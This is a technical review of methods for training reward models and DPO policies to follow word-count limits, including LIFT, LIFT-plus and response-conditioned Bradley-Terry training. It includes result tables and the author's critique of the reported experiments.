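If ordinary reward models fail the length test because their training data contains almost no length instructions, adding some should help. Cai and colleagues tried this by extending length-instruction fine-tuning (LIFT), a method Yuan and colleagues developed for training policies.

### How LIFT relabels preference pairs

In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, Yuan and colleagues added length limits to existing preference pairs, without collecting new responses or human judgments. They dropped any pair whose responses differed by fewer than 10 words. They made two new pairs from each remaining pair, each with an "or less" instruction before the original request. One had a limit 10 words above the length of the longer response, so both responses obeyed it and the annotators' label was kept. The other had a random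 limit between the two lengths, so only the shorter response obeyed it and became the chosen one.

If annotators preferred the 70-word handwriting answer to the 31-word one, it remains the chosen response under the instruction "80 words or less". Under "50 words or less" it is too long, so the 31-word answer becomes the chosen response, even if its advice is less useful. If annotators preferred the 31-word answer, it is the chosen response under both limits.

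Yuan and colleagues started with 3,200 OpenAssistant pairs. The chosen response was longer in 1,894 of them and shorter in 1,083, and the other 223 were too close in length to use. That gives 5,954 new pairs, of which 1,894 should have a reversed label under LIFT's rules. (The paper puts the number of reversals at 1,083, which looks like a slip, since in those pairs the chosen response was already the shorter one.)

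Only the pairs in which both responses obey require a model to use the number in the length limit. A model that preferred the shorter response whenever the instruction contained "or less" would be right about all 2,977 pairs in which only one response obeys and 1,083 of the others, for a total of 68%. To get the remaining 1,894 right, it has to determine that the longer response is also within the limit.

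### Length limits in 2024 and 2026

To test policies, Yuan and colleagues added maximum lengths to the prompts in two benchmarks of general requests, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. They collected answers to each request from GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large. In AlpacaEval-LI, which has 802 prompts, the limit is the length of the shortest of the three answers, and the policy's answer is compared with that shortest answer. MT-Bench-LI gives each of 80 questions three different limits, for 240 prompts.

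A response that exceeds the limit loses automatically, no matter how good its content is or how far over it goes. Otherwise, an LLM judge (a general language model prompted to compare responses) decides which answer is better without seeing the limit.

Several leading models of 2024 often exceeded the length limits in AlpacaEval-LI. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo did so on 49.3% of prompts and Claude 3 Opus on 37.0%. The much weaker Llama-3-8B-Instruct did so on only 7.0%, so general ability doesn't explain which models complied. Adding the limit to the prompt did shorten GPT-4 Turbo's average answer from 277 words to 187, but its answers were often still too long.

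A Llama-2-70B policy trained with LIFT broke 7.1% of the length limits, compared with 65.8% for one trained with ordinary DPO. When Yuan and colleagues cut the limits to a tenth of their original size, the LIFT policy still broke fewer than 10% of them, while the ordinary policy broke nearly all.

Recent models still have trouble with length limits. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero, et al., 2026) asked models for military planning briefs of at most 3,000 words and enforced the cap before grading. Sixteen models wrote at least 480 briefs in total, and only 285 stayed below the cap. The task requires a lot of material, which may make models more likely to exceed the limit.

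Models can struggle with short ranges too. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026), seven models wrote aesthetic critiques that averaged 240 to 397 words when the prompt gave no range. When the prompt asked for 30 to 60 words, the models' averages fell to between 48 and 118.

Models struggle to write an exact number of words even in a single sentence. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. The models hit the target 49.5% of the time, with an average error of 0.71 words. The success rate fell to 28.9% when the request was reworded as "Avoid using any number of words other than" followed by the target number.

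### LIFT-plus and its three variants

LIFT covers only upper limits, so it doesn't train a model to prefer a longer response when an instruction asks for one. Cai and colleagues added lower limits ("50 words or more") and called the result LIFT-plus.

For their first experiments with reward models, they left out the pairs in which both responses obey. They worried that such pairs would teach a model to disregard the added sentence. From the pairs in which only one response obeys, they built three training sets:

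- The reversed-order set uses the limit that the annotators' rejected response obeys, so the label flips.
- The original-order set uses the limit that the annotators' chosen response obeys, so the label stays.
- The no-semantic-prompt set is the same as the original-order set, except that the words "empty prompt" replace the user's request.

Suppose again that annotators preferred the 70-word handwriting answer, and that the limit is 50 words.

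| Training set | Prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pair | handwriting request | 70 words | 31 words |
| Reversed order | "50 words or less" and the request | 31 words | 70 words |
| Original order | "50 words or more" and the request | 70 words | 31 words |
| No semantic prompt | "50 words or more" and "empty prompt" | 70 words | 31 words |

If annotators had preferred the 31-word answer, "less" and "more" would swap places. Each set therefore contains both kinds of limit. Cai and colleagues also mixed the ordinary pairs into each set, so every model was trained on the pair in the top row and one of the other three.

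With the reversed-order set, the same two responses appear with opposite labels, so a model must use the prompt to get everything right. Mao and colleagues used the same structure in their experiment with "as long as possible" and "as short as possible".

The original-order set does not require this. The 70-word answer wins with and without the limit, so a scorer that ignores the instruction could fit both pairs perfectly. But the instruction contains "or more" whenever the longer response won and "or less" whenever the shorter one did, so a model that learns this pattern can predict the winner in the added pairs without assessing quality.

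Training therefore strongly favors learning the length instruction. A fixed bonus for length barely lowers the average loss on ordinary pairs, but the rule "less means shorter, more means longer" ranks every added pair correctly, and a model that applies it confidently can bring the loss on those pairs close to zero.

### Length accuracy jumps, quality accuracy doesn't

The models learned to follow length instructions. In the next table, each cell under a LIFT-plus variant gives length accuracy followed by quality accuracy, in per cent. The last column gives quality accuracy after training on ordinary pairs alone, which had left length accuracy near 50%.

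| Starting model | Reversed order | Original order | No semantic prompt | Quality, ordinary pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Base | 85.6 / 58.8 | 87.8 / 59.4 | 89.7 / 58.3 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 86.5 / 60.1 | 85.2 / 63.2 | 85.5 / 61.0 | 60.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 91.3 / 51.3 | 88.1 / 57.7 | 88.8 / 50.3 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 95.2 / 60.1 | 92.3 / 56.7 | 90.7 / 58.0 | 55.6 |

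All twelve length accuracies are between 85% and 95%. The two Qwen2.5-7B models reached 84% and 85% with LIFT-plus. When Cai and colleagues repeated the experiment with Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, three instruct models reached 86%, 93% and 93%.

The most surprising result comes from the models trained without semantic prompts. They applied the length rule in the length test, where every limit comes with a real request, even though their added pairs never combined the two. They therefore didn't need to learn the rule separately for each kind of question.

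Quality accuracy stayed between 50% and 63%. Six of the twelve quality accuracies were higher than after ordinary training and six were lower. Most of the differences were under three points, which is within the noise for a test of a few hundred items. The clear exception was Llama-3.1-8B-Base, which lost 7.7 points with the reversed-order set and 8.8 with no semantic prompt. Cai and colleagues describe quality accuracy as lower than after ordinary training and conclude that the models put length ahead of meaning, but their results are more mixed than that.

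The HH-RLHF results support their interpretation better, since all three models lost quality accuracy, by 0.6, 5.1 and 4.8 points. Direct training on length instructions probably harms some models' judgment of quality, but it doesn't harm all of them.

Cai and colleagues also expected that a model with a clear perception of length would stop favouring long answers where no limit applied. But when they rewrote the same answer at three lengths, the LIFT-plus models' scores still rose with length, as the ordinary models' scores had. A reward model can learn to obey "50 words or less" and still prefer longer answers when the prompt sets no limit, because it can apply the rule only when the prompt contains the added sentence.

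### How fast the models learned, and one that forgot

Cai and colleagues tracked Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as they trained on the reversed-order set. Length accuracy rose quickly. Quality accuracy rose much more slowly, began to fall once length accuracy had peaked, and then levelled off.

They take the decline as a sign that the models were overfitting to length instructions. It could also be ordinary overfitting, since the models trained repeatedly on a small set of pairs. A model trained without length instructions might show the same decline, but the plot doesn't include one. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still finished with higher quality accuracy than its ordinary counterpart (60.1% against 55.6%), so any late loss didn't cancel its earlier gains.

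The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct were quite different. After LIFT-plus training, its length accuracy was only 67.63%, while its quality accuracy was 68.91%, almost 11 points above the ordinary model's. Its base version followed the usual pattern, with 87.82% for length and 60.26% for quality.

The instruct version trained normally at first, with its length accuracy rising and its quality accuracy lagging behind the ordinary model's. After about 60 steps, its length accuracy dropped sharply and its quality accuracy started to climb. Cai and colleagues call the result unreasonable and suspect a cause specific to the model.

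The model began to follow length instructions and then largely stopped, although the data hadn't changed. A low final score therefore doesn't prove that a model was unable to learn the task. One run isn't enough to establish the cause, but it may be that a single score can't reflect both length and quality well. Most of the other models, however, became much more accurate on length with little or no loss in quality.

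### Missing ability or missing examples?

The ordinary and LIFT-plus reward models have the same architecture and starting weights but different training data. The OpenAssistant training set seems to hold only about 2,300 pairs, so if each yielded one added pair, the models needed only a couple of thousand length instructions to learn from. Extra training alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, because training on HH-RLHF pairs without length instructions left two of three models near 50%.

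This is strong evidence against the idea that the ordinary models can't detect length differences of the size found in the test. A model with no access to length could not have picked the right response nine times in ten. A better explanation for the earlier failure is that nothing in training had connected the words "or less" and "or more" to the lengths of the responses. The results also reduce the concern raised by Mao and colleagues' experiment, in which contrasting prompts seemed not to help. That experiment measured general accuracy on RewardBench, not whether the models followed the added sentences, and Cai and colleagues' models did learn to follow length instructions from data with the same structure.

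LIFT-plus training may have created an ability to represent length, but evidence from inside a language model makes this less likely. In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the models that Cai and colleagues started from, write 100 responses, and used a linear formula to predict each response's length from the model's hidden states. At the last token, the prediction worked well from the second of 28 layers onwards, and it worked best after the model was trained on length. A standard reward model computes its score from the hidden state at the last token, so information about length is available to it, though the experiment doesn't show that a reward model uses this information.

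Zhang, Du and colleagues blame poor length-following on weak "length cognition", and part of their evidence supports this. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a reward for hitting a target length, which raised its score on a benchmark of length instructions from 53.8 to 70.9 out of 100. Adding a word-counting exercise raised the score to 80.6. But training models on the counting exercise alone hardly changed compliance. A better sense of length seems to help a model hit a precise target, but only after it has learned to act on the instruction.

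None of this shows that the reward models count words, and language models generally count them poorly. *LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) asked models to state the word count of what they had just written. Many were wrong, and GLM-4-9B-Chat tended to report the number in the instruction regardless of the real length. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (Xie and Lee, 2025) asked GPT-4.1 for texts of exactly 1 to 1,000 words. With no counting aid, the model controlled length only roughly, hitting the target 1.9% of the time and missing by an average of 24%. When it had to write a visible countdown before each word, it succeeded 94.2% of the time.

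The length test requires only a rough estimate of length. An error of 24% would seldom matter when comparing 31 words with 70, and a model needs only the word "less" or "more" from the instruction to settle each item. The same is true of Cai and colleagues' three training sets, so neither the training nor the test penalises a model for ignoring the number. Both also use the same two sentences to state the limit. Zhan and colleagues' results show how much a change of wording can matter to a model that writes answers, and a reward model trained on one phrasing might be just as sensitive.

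Cai and colleagues did run one check on the number. They took pairs in which annotators had preferred the shorter response and scored each pair under eight "or less" limits. For answers of 31 and 70 words, the limits would be 11, 21, 31, 44, 57, 70, 80 and 90. Both answers exceed the two lowest limits and meet the three highest, so only quality should separate their scores there. Only the shorter answer meets the limits from 31 to 57, so its lead in score should grow at those limits.

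A model that used only the word "less" and ignored the number would score the shorter answer higher by the same amount at all eight limits. In the two LIFT-plus models tested, the shorter answer's lead rose and then fell as the limit increased, so the number had some influence on the scores. But the lead did not return to its starting level when the limit was high enough for both answers, so the limit was still affecting the comparison when it should no longer have mattered. A policy trained on such preferences could learn to write far less than a limit allows, and Cai and colleagues' LIFT-plus policies did write very short answers.

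## Comparing two prompts for one response: response-conditioned training

LIFT-plus taught reward models a length rule, but it did not reliably improve their judgment of quality, and they still scored long answers higher when the prompt set no limit. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the form of the comparison, since LIFT-plus pairs, like ordinary ones, compare two responses to the same prompt. Their alternative, the response-conditioned Bradley-Terry model, keeps the response fixed and compares two prompts. The model learns, for example, that a 70-word answer suits a plain request for handwriting tips better than it suits the same request with "50 words or less" in front.

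### Broken limits and obeyed limits

Cai and colleagues make two new comparisons from each ordinary preference pair. In a broken-limit pair, they add a length limit to the prompt that the chosen response breaks, so the reward model should score that response higher with the original prompt. In an obeyed-limit pair, they add a limit that the rejected response obeys, so the model should score that response higher with the limit. Word counts determine the labels, so making the pairs requires no outside language model, as Cai and colleagues note in their ICLR slides.

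Suppose annotators preferred the 70-word handwriting answer to the 31-word one. "50 words or less" can then serve in both new pairs, though the two limits need not be the same. A reward model might give these (invented) scores:

| Response | Plain request | Request with "50 words or less" |
|---|---|---|
| 70-word answer (chosen) | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 31-word answer (rejected) | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The ordinary pair compares the two scores in the "plain request" column. The broken-limit pair compares the two scores for the 70-word answer, and the obeyed-limit pair compares the two for the 31-word answer. The invented scores are in the correct order in all three comparisons. If annotators had preferred the 31-word answer, the limit could be "50 words or more" instead.

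Write $x$ for the plain prompt, $x_b$ for the prompt with a limit that the chosen response $y_c$ breaks, and $x_o$ for the prompt with a limit that the rejected response $y_r$ obeys. The Bradley-Terry formula carries over, with prompts competing instead of responses:

$$P(x \succ x_b \mid y_c)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x_b,y_c)\big),\qquad P(x_o \succ x \mid y_r)=\sigma\big(r(x_o,y_r)-r(x,y_r)\big).$$

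In the example the differences are 1.0 and 0.2, so the probabilities are about 0.73 and 0.55. The loss on the added pairs is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x_b,y_c)\big)\big]\;-\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x_o,y_r)-r(x,y_r)\big)\big],$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of the obeyed-limit pairs, usually 1. The example gives $0.31+0.60=0.91$. Most of that comes from the obeyed-limit pair, where the model is less sure of the right answer.

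Cai and colleagues trained the model on the added pairs and the ordinary ones together, so it learned from three comparisons for every one in ordinary training.

The length test compares the 70-word answer with the 31-word answer under the limit, but none of the three comparisons does, so the model has to learn this ranking indirectly. Suppose the chosen 70-word answer leads by $D$ under the plain prompt, breaking the limit lowers its score by $a$, and obeying the limit raises the other answer's score by $b$. Under the limit, the shorter answer then leads by $a+b-D$, which in the example is $1.0+0.2-0.8=0.4$. If the quality gap $D$ were 1.5 instead of 0.8, the 70-word answer would still win despite breaking the limit. The length test is an easier case for the method because its two versions have the same meaning, so $D$ should be small.

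### What cancels

In an ordinary pair, a model can lower its loss by scoring the longer response higher. In the added pairs it can't, because the response is the same on both sides. To see what is left, split a score into three parts:

$$r(x,y)=s(y)+h(x)+m(x,y).$$

Here $s$ depends only on the response, $h$ only on the prompt, and $m$ on how well the two fit together. A fixed bonus for length is part of $s$, while compliance with a length limit is part of $m$ because it depends on both the limit and the response. When two responses to the same prompt are compared, $h$ cancels but $s$ remains, so a model can do well enough using $s$ alone. Comparing two prompts for the same response cancels $s$, including the length bonus.

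The added pairs therefore neither reward nor penalise a preference for long answers, and the ordinary pairs that produce this preference are still in the training set. On this argument alone, a model should be about as biased on plain prompts as it would have been without the added pairs. Cai and colleagues expect the bias to shrink, because they argue that comparing a prompt with its length-limited versions makes the model perceive length explicitly, and that this explicit understanding then displaces the implicit bias. The algebra doesn't show that displacement, so the evidence for it has to come from the experiments.

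Because $h$ no longer cancels, a model could now lower its loss by changing the score whenever the prompt contains any length instruction. Training uses two kinds of pair to discourage this new shortcut. Broken-limit pairs reward lowering the score and obeyed-limit pairs reward raising it, so changing the score the same way for every length instruction can't satisfy both.

Even then, a model could use a subtler shortcut. Chosen responses always come with limits they break, and rejected responses with limits they obey. A model that could recognise a good answer could therefore score good answers lower and weak ones higher whenever it saw a limit, without considering length. This would not help it on the length test, where both versions come from a chosen response.

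### Should an obeyed limit raise the score?

The label for an answer that breaks the length limit is hard to dispute, because an answer that doesn't follow an explicit request is worse than the same answer to a prompt without that request.

The obeyed-limit label is more doubtful. It rests on Cai and colleagues' assumption that a response deserves a higher score for meeting an extra requirement. Equal scores seem at least as reasonable, because the 31-word answer is no more useful to someone who asked for at most 50 words than to someone who didn't mention length. The answer would also meet a limit of 1,000 words, which is easy to do.

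Treating scores as relative to the other answers a limit allows could justify the label for upper limits, but not for lower ones. "50 words or less" rules out all the longer and fuller answers, so a 31-word answer ranks higher among those that remain. "20 words or more" rules out only very short answers, most of them probably worse than the 31-word one, so its standing among the remaining answers would fall.

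*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical requirement that Bradley-Terry comparisons use responses to the same prompt. It also shows that, if the scores for each prompt follow a normal distribution, two scores from different prompts differ by more in expectation than two from the same prompt, which makes the comparisons clearer. These findings support comparing across prompts in general, but they don't establish whether the obeyed-limit label is correct, because the paper compares different responses and labels them by which one is better.

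The assumption probably does little harm to ranking. If every response that obeys a limit gets the same bonus, the bonus cancels out when two such responses are compared. The assumption would matter to a developer who compared scores across prompts, for instance by discarding training examples below some fixed score.

Another design would avoid the problem. The 31-word answer could appear once with "50 words or less" and once with "50 words or more", with the first prompt labeled as preferred. The 70-word answer could appear with the same two prompts and the opposite label. Because both prompts would contain a length instruction, the reward model couldn't predict the label just by detecting one, and nobody would need to decide how a prompt with a length limit should compare with one without.

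### Quality and length scores

The response-conditioned models did well on both tests. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with quality accuracy after ordinary training for comparison.

| Starting model | Quality, ordinary | Quality, response-conditioned | Length, response-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Base | 59.1 | 69.6 | 86.2 |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 60.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 54.3 | 70.7 | 88.1 |
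| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.3 | 73.1 | 92.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 59.0 | 70.5 | 88.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.6 | 72.4 | 93.3 |

The method roughly matches LIFT-plus on length, beating it on both Qwen2.5-7B models and trailing by one to three points on the other four. It improved quality more, with every model gaining at least 10 points over ordinary training. LIFT-plus raised quality by about five points on Qwen2.5-7B-Base and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and left it level or lower on the other four. ODIN, which tries to remove the effect of length from the score, reached 56% to 68% on quality and stayed near 50% on length.

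The later version of the paper adds two larger models. Cai and colleagues report that quality accuracy rose from 53.5% to 63.6% for Gemma-2-9B-it and from 65.6% to 81.7% for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. There is no sign that the method becomes less effective as models grow, although 14 billion parameters is still small compared with leading models.

The size of the quality gain is less certain than it appears in the table, because the two quality columns may come from different versions of the test. Four of the six ordinary scores are possible on a test of 376 items but not on one of 312, while five of the six response-conditioned scores are possible on 312 items but not on 376. If Cai and colleagues dropped 64 flawed or ambiguous items, any model might score higher on the smaller set. Qwen2.5-7B-Base is the only model whose scores are both possible on 376 items, and it gained 16.5 points, so a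 different test can't account for the whole improvement.

In the HH-RLHF experiment, Cai and colleagues trained three instruct models on Anthropic's data and tested them on the same OpenAssistant-based sets. This comparison is cleaner because all of its quality scores are consistent with a test set of 312 items.

| Starting model | Quality, ordinary | Quality, response-conditioned | Length, response-conditioned |
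|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 58.7 | 61.2 | 85.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.5 | 65.4 | 91.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.1 | 69.2 | 91.0 |

Length accuracy held up, but the quality gains shrank to 2.6, 2.9 and 6.1 points. On 312 items, that means 8, 9 and 19 more correct answers, and either of the two smaller gains could be due to chance. Cai and colleagues describe this setting as harder because the training and test conversations come from different sources. That difference and the mismatch between test sets in the main experiment probably both contribute to the smaller gains.

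### Why would quality improve at all?

There is direct evidence that response-conditioned training reduced length bias, which should improve quality accuracy if the bias had been holding it back. On the answers that Cai and colleagues had rewritten at three lengths, the response-conditioned versions of Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave scores that varied much less with length than those from the ordinary and LIFT-plus versions.

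But the added pairs also carry information about quality. They rank the plain prompt higher with every chosen response and lower with every rejected one. Training therefore pushes $r(x,y_c)$ up and $r(x,y_r)$ down, and quality accuracy measures whether the first is higher than the second. Some of the gain may come from this extra training on quality rather than from learning about length.

A simple control would separate the two explanations. In a random half of the pairs, the chosen response would get a length limit it meets and the rejected response one it breaks, with the reverse in the other half. The model would train on as many length comparisons as before, but they would no longer reveal which response annotators preferred. If quality accuracy still rose by 10 points, the gain would come from learning about length.

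An experiment on format suggests that the gain isn't limited to length or to answers that GPT-4o rewrote. Cai and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with formatting requirements, taking the correct option as the chosen response and a random wrong option as the rejected one. They built response-conditioned pairs from prompts with format requirements. For the evaluation, a program applied a random format to the right answer in one item and to the wrong answer in a matching item, so a preference for formatted text could not improve the overall score.

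Accuracy rose from 76.3% to 79.2% for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, from 82.4% to 89.3% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 79.4% to 84.2% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. LIFT-style training lowered accuracy slightly for two of the models and by about four points for the third. These questions have correct answers, so the result doesn't depend on GPT-4o's judgment. But accuracy only measures whether the model picks the right answer, not whether it follows the format requirement.

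Cai and colleagues also varied the share of added pairs from none to all of them, and conclude that 40% of the pairs brought about 70% of the gain in quality. Their own figures put it at 61% for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. There is a stranger problem with the second model. If $p$ is the share of added pairs, all nine of its intermediate accuracies match

$$59.31+13.76\,\big(1-(1-p)^2\big)$$

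to two decimal places. Nine separate training runs would not land so exactly on a curve, and a test of 312 or 376 items can't even produce most of the values. They look like interpolated or smoothed figures, so they are little help in working out how much data the method needs. Cai and colleagues also built both of the main test sets themselves, and a replication by someone else, on other test items, would be worth more than a further result on these.

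### Eight limits for the same two answers

The experiment with eight successive "or less" limits is a better check than the length test of whether the number matters. As the limit increased, the shorter answer's lead rose and then fell. Once both answers met the limit, the lead fell back to its starting level with the response-conditioned models, but only part of the way with the LIFT-plus versions of the same two models.

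So these models' scores depend on the number as well as the word beside it. They stop penalising the longer answer once the limit is loose enough, as a good judge would when comparing answers of 31 and 70 words under "80 words or less". Holding the response fixed plausibly helps. In a LIFT-plus pair, the model can compare the lengths of the two responses during training, and the word "less" is then enough to tell it which to prefer. A broken-limit or obeyed-limit pair has only one response, so the model can only compare its length with the number.

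A model could judge some of these pairs correctly without using the number in the instruction. If most limits in the data were near 150 words, for example, a model that treated every longer response as breaking an "or less" limit would often be right. But such a model would give the shorter answer the same lead at all eight limits, so the rise and fall in that lead is evidence against this explanation.

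The comparison is a little unfair to LIFT-plus. Its reward models apparently trained without the pairs in which both responses obey the length instruction, and only those pairs require a model to use the number in the instruction. Adding them back might have fixed the problem without the need to compare two prompts for one response.

The curves are also averages over many pairs, with widely spaced limits. They show that the models react to roughly where the limit falls, but not whether a model can tell that an 83-word answer breaks an 80-word limit. The experiment also did not include "or more" limits.

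### Training with only one kind of pair

Cai and colleagues tested whether both kinds of pair are necessary by leaving out one at a time while keeping the ordinary pairs in the training set. Each cell gives length accuracy followed by quality accuracy, in per cent.

| Starting model | Broken-limit pairs only | Obeyed-limit pairs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Base | 36.2 / 55.6 | 45.8 / 58.8 | 86.2 / 69.6 |
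| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 44.9 / 57.7 | 45.5 / 59.3 | 84.6 / 71.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 32.7 / 50.5 | 44.9 / 50.3 | 88.5 / 70.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 33.7 / 52.1 | 37.2 / 58.5 | 93.3 / 72.4 |

With one kind missing, length accuracy fell to between 33% and 46%, and most of the gain in quality disappeared too.

The shortcut through $h$ explains why. A model trained only on broken-limit pairs can reach a loss of about 0.007 on them by cutting the score by 5 points whenever it finds a length instruction, without checking the response. To confirm that something like this had happened, Cai and colleagues took the quality set and added limits that the better response obeyed. The model trained only on broken-limit pairs consistently scored that response lower with the limit than without it. They found a similar one-sided reaction in the model trained only on obeyed-limit pairs.

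With equal numbers of obeyed-limit and broken-limit pairs, a model that reacts the same way to every limit does best by not reacting at all, which leaves the loss at 0.693, the level of guessing. It can only improve by learning which limits the response obeys. Even a modest share of obeyed-limit pairs should be enough to make the shortcut of a constant reaction ineffective. With 30 for every 100 broken-limit pairs, the best constant reaction still leaves an average loss of about 0.54.

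Another experiment by Cai and colleagues fits that result. They kept all the broken-limit pairs and added the obeyed-limit pairs a tenth at a time. Length accuracy rose steeply until about 30% of the obeyed-limit pairs had been added, then more slowly, while quality accuracy rose more gradually.

The paper's text describes the length accuracies in the table as hovering around 50%, but four of the eight are far below that. Guessing on 312 items would usually give between 44.5% and 55.5%, and the other four scores are near the bottom of that range. Llama-3.1-8B-Base, trained on broken-limit pairs, got only 102 items right, about six standard errors below the 156 expected from guessing. Reversing all its choices would make it right about two-thirds of the time, so its choices follow some consistent pattern.

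The explanation for the model's consistency depends on the test's mix of limits, which is not reported. If most items use "or less", the low score could simply reflect a preference for longer versions. If every pair appears under both kinds of limit, the model must be shifting towards the wrong version when the limit changes. A reaction to the presence of a limit can't affect which version wins if it changes both scores equally.

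In either case, the failure is evidence against the simplest explanation for the ordinary models' poor scores, that they had never been trained on length instructions. These models were trained on many and still failed. Their training lacked a contrast that required them to compare the limit with the response.

### The version for direct preference optimization

In DPO, the policy's own log-ratio stands in for the reward. Written out in full, for the policy that best satisfies the penalised reinforcement-learning objective, the relation is

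$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities of all responses to $x$ add up to 1. In ordinary DPO both responses share a prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels, which is fortunate because nobody can compute it.

When the two prompts differ, this cancellation fails. Comparing the plain prompt with the broken-limit prompt leaves behind a term $\beta\log\big(Z(x)/Z(x_b)\big)$. Cai and colleagues therefore start from a modified objective and use the probability of the prompt and response together, $\pi(x,y)$. If the policy's probabilities range over whole texts, prompts included, there is a single normalising number for all of them and it cancels again. Putting the resulting expression for the score into the response-conditioned loss gives, for a broken-limit pair,

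$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(x,y_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x,y_c)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(x_b,y_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_b,y_c)}\right).$$

The term for a pair in which the response obeys the length limit has the same form, with $(x_o,y_r)$ as the winner and $(x,y_r)$ as the loser. The two terms have equal weight.

A drawback of this change is that the loss now includes the policy's probability for the prompt itself, since $\pi(x,y)=\pi(x)\,\pi(y\mid x)$. A policy could lower its loss on broken-limit pairs by treating sentences like "50 words or less" as unlikely text, without improving its answers. Obeyed-limit pairs have the opposite effect, so here too each kind of pair discourages the shortcut that the other allows. DPO code usually counts only the probabilities of the response's tokens. Using such code here would remove the prompt's probability from the loss, but it would also ignore the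 leftover $Z$ term, making the loss an approximation.

The assumption about obeyed limits is easier to defend for a policy than for a reward model. Suppose half of a policy's answers to the plain request run over 50 words. To obey "50 words or less" every time, the policy has to shift that half of its probability onto shorter answers, which become twice as likely on average. An answer can become more likely this way without being any better.

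## What trained policies do when given a length limit

In the length test, a reward model chooses between two finished answers. A policy has to write its own answer, which may be unlike any in the test pairs, such as a seven-word reply to a request that allows 180 words. Cai and colleagues trained policies with several versions of DPO and then gave them length limits.

### One number, two limits

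They started from AlpacaEval-LI, Yuan and colleagues' set of 802 prompts with upper length limits averaging 180 words. They then made a second copy in which they changed "or less" to "or more" and kept the numbers the same, so "120 words or less" became "120 words or more".

Cai and colleagues count words to check whether an answer meets its limit. To judge quality, GPT-4o compares the answer with one from the model the policy started from and labels it a win, a tie or a loss. Cai and colleagues report only the share of wins, so a policy with a 45% win rate could have won more often than it lost. Each policy is also compared with its own starting model, so win rates are hard to compare across starting models.

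One of Cai and colleagues' policies met 6% of its upper limits and still won 34% of the comparisons, so they seem to have dropped the rule that an answer over the limit automatically loses.

### Ordinary DPO

These policies trained on the OpenAssistant preference pairs, with no length instructions added.

| Starting model | Words, no limit | "Or less": limits met | "Or less": words | "Or more": limits met | "Or more": words |
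|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 517 | 5.74% | 544 | 99.75% | 681 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 436 | 13.59% | 424 | 89.03% | 449 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 261 | 89.65% | 137 | 84.29% | 250 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 248 | 87.66% | 150 | 98.25% | 279 |

The policy from Qwen2.5-7B-Base met nearly every lower limit, but it would have done so even if the prompts had not included them. It writes about 500 words whatever the prompt asks for, which is enough to meet a lower limit of 180 words. Cai and colleagues make the same point and treat the upper limits as the fairer test.

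Both versions of each prompt use the same number, so the two rates can be added. If a policy ignores the limit, each answer meets one version and breaks the other (unless it hits the number exactly), so the rates should sum to about 100%. A policy that always obeys would reach 200%. The two Base policies reach 105% and 103%. The Qwen Base policy met 46 of the 802 upper limits, so it obeyed both versions of at most 46 prompts. It lengthened its answers when asked for more words, but also lengthened them slightly when asked for fewer.

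*Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, by Yuan and colleagues, gives independent evidence of the same thing. When prompts stated a length limit, a Llama-2-70B policy trained from the base model with ordinary DPO exceeded it 65.8% of the time. When the prompts left the limits out, 60.7% of the policy's answers were longer than those limits would have allowed.

The Instruct policies are very different, with sums of 174% and 186%. They were trained on the same preference pairs, so their ability to follow length limits must come from the developers' earlier training. Ordinary DPO seems to have little effect on this ability. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, the share of upper limits that Llama-3-8B-Instruct broke rose by only 0.1 percentage points after DPO.

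This is awkward for anyone who wants to judge a reward model by looking at a policy. Ordinary reward models built from these same two Instruct models, on the same pairs, scored close to 50% on the length test. The explanation is in the relation behind DPO, where the ideal policy is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ can supply all of the obedience while the reward $r$ supplies none.

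Training on a reward that ignores the limit can still weaken that obedience. Suppose a starting model, told "50 words or less", is nine times as likely to write the 31-word handwriting answer as the 70-word one. If the reward scores the longer answer 0.3 higher and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds of the longer answer rise by a factor of $e^3$, about 20. The policy now breaks the limit about 69% of the time. Whether an Instruct policy still follows the limit after training therefore depends on what the reward model has learned and how strongly training optimizes the reward.

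### Answers of six or seven words

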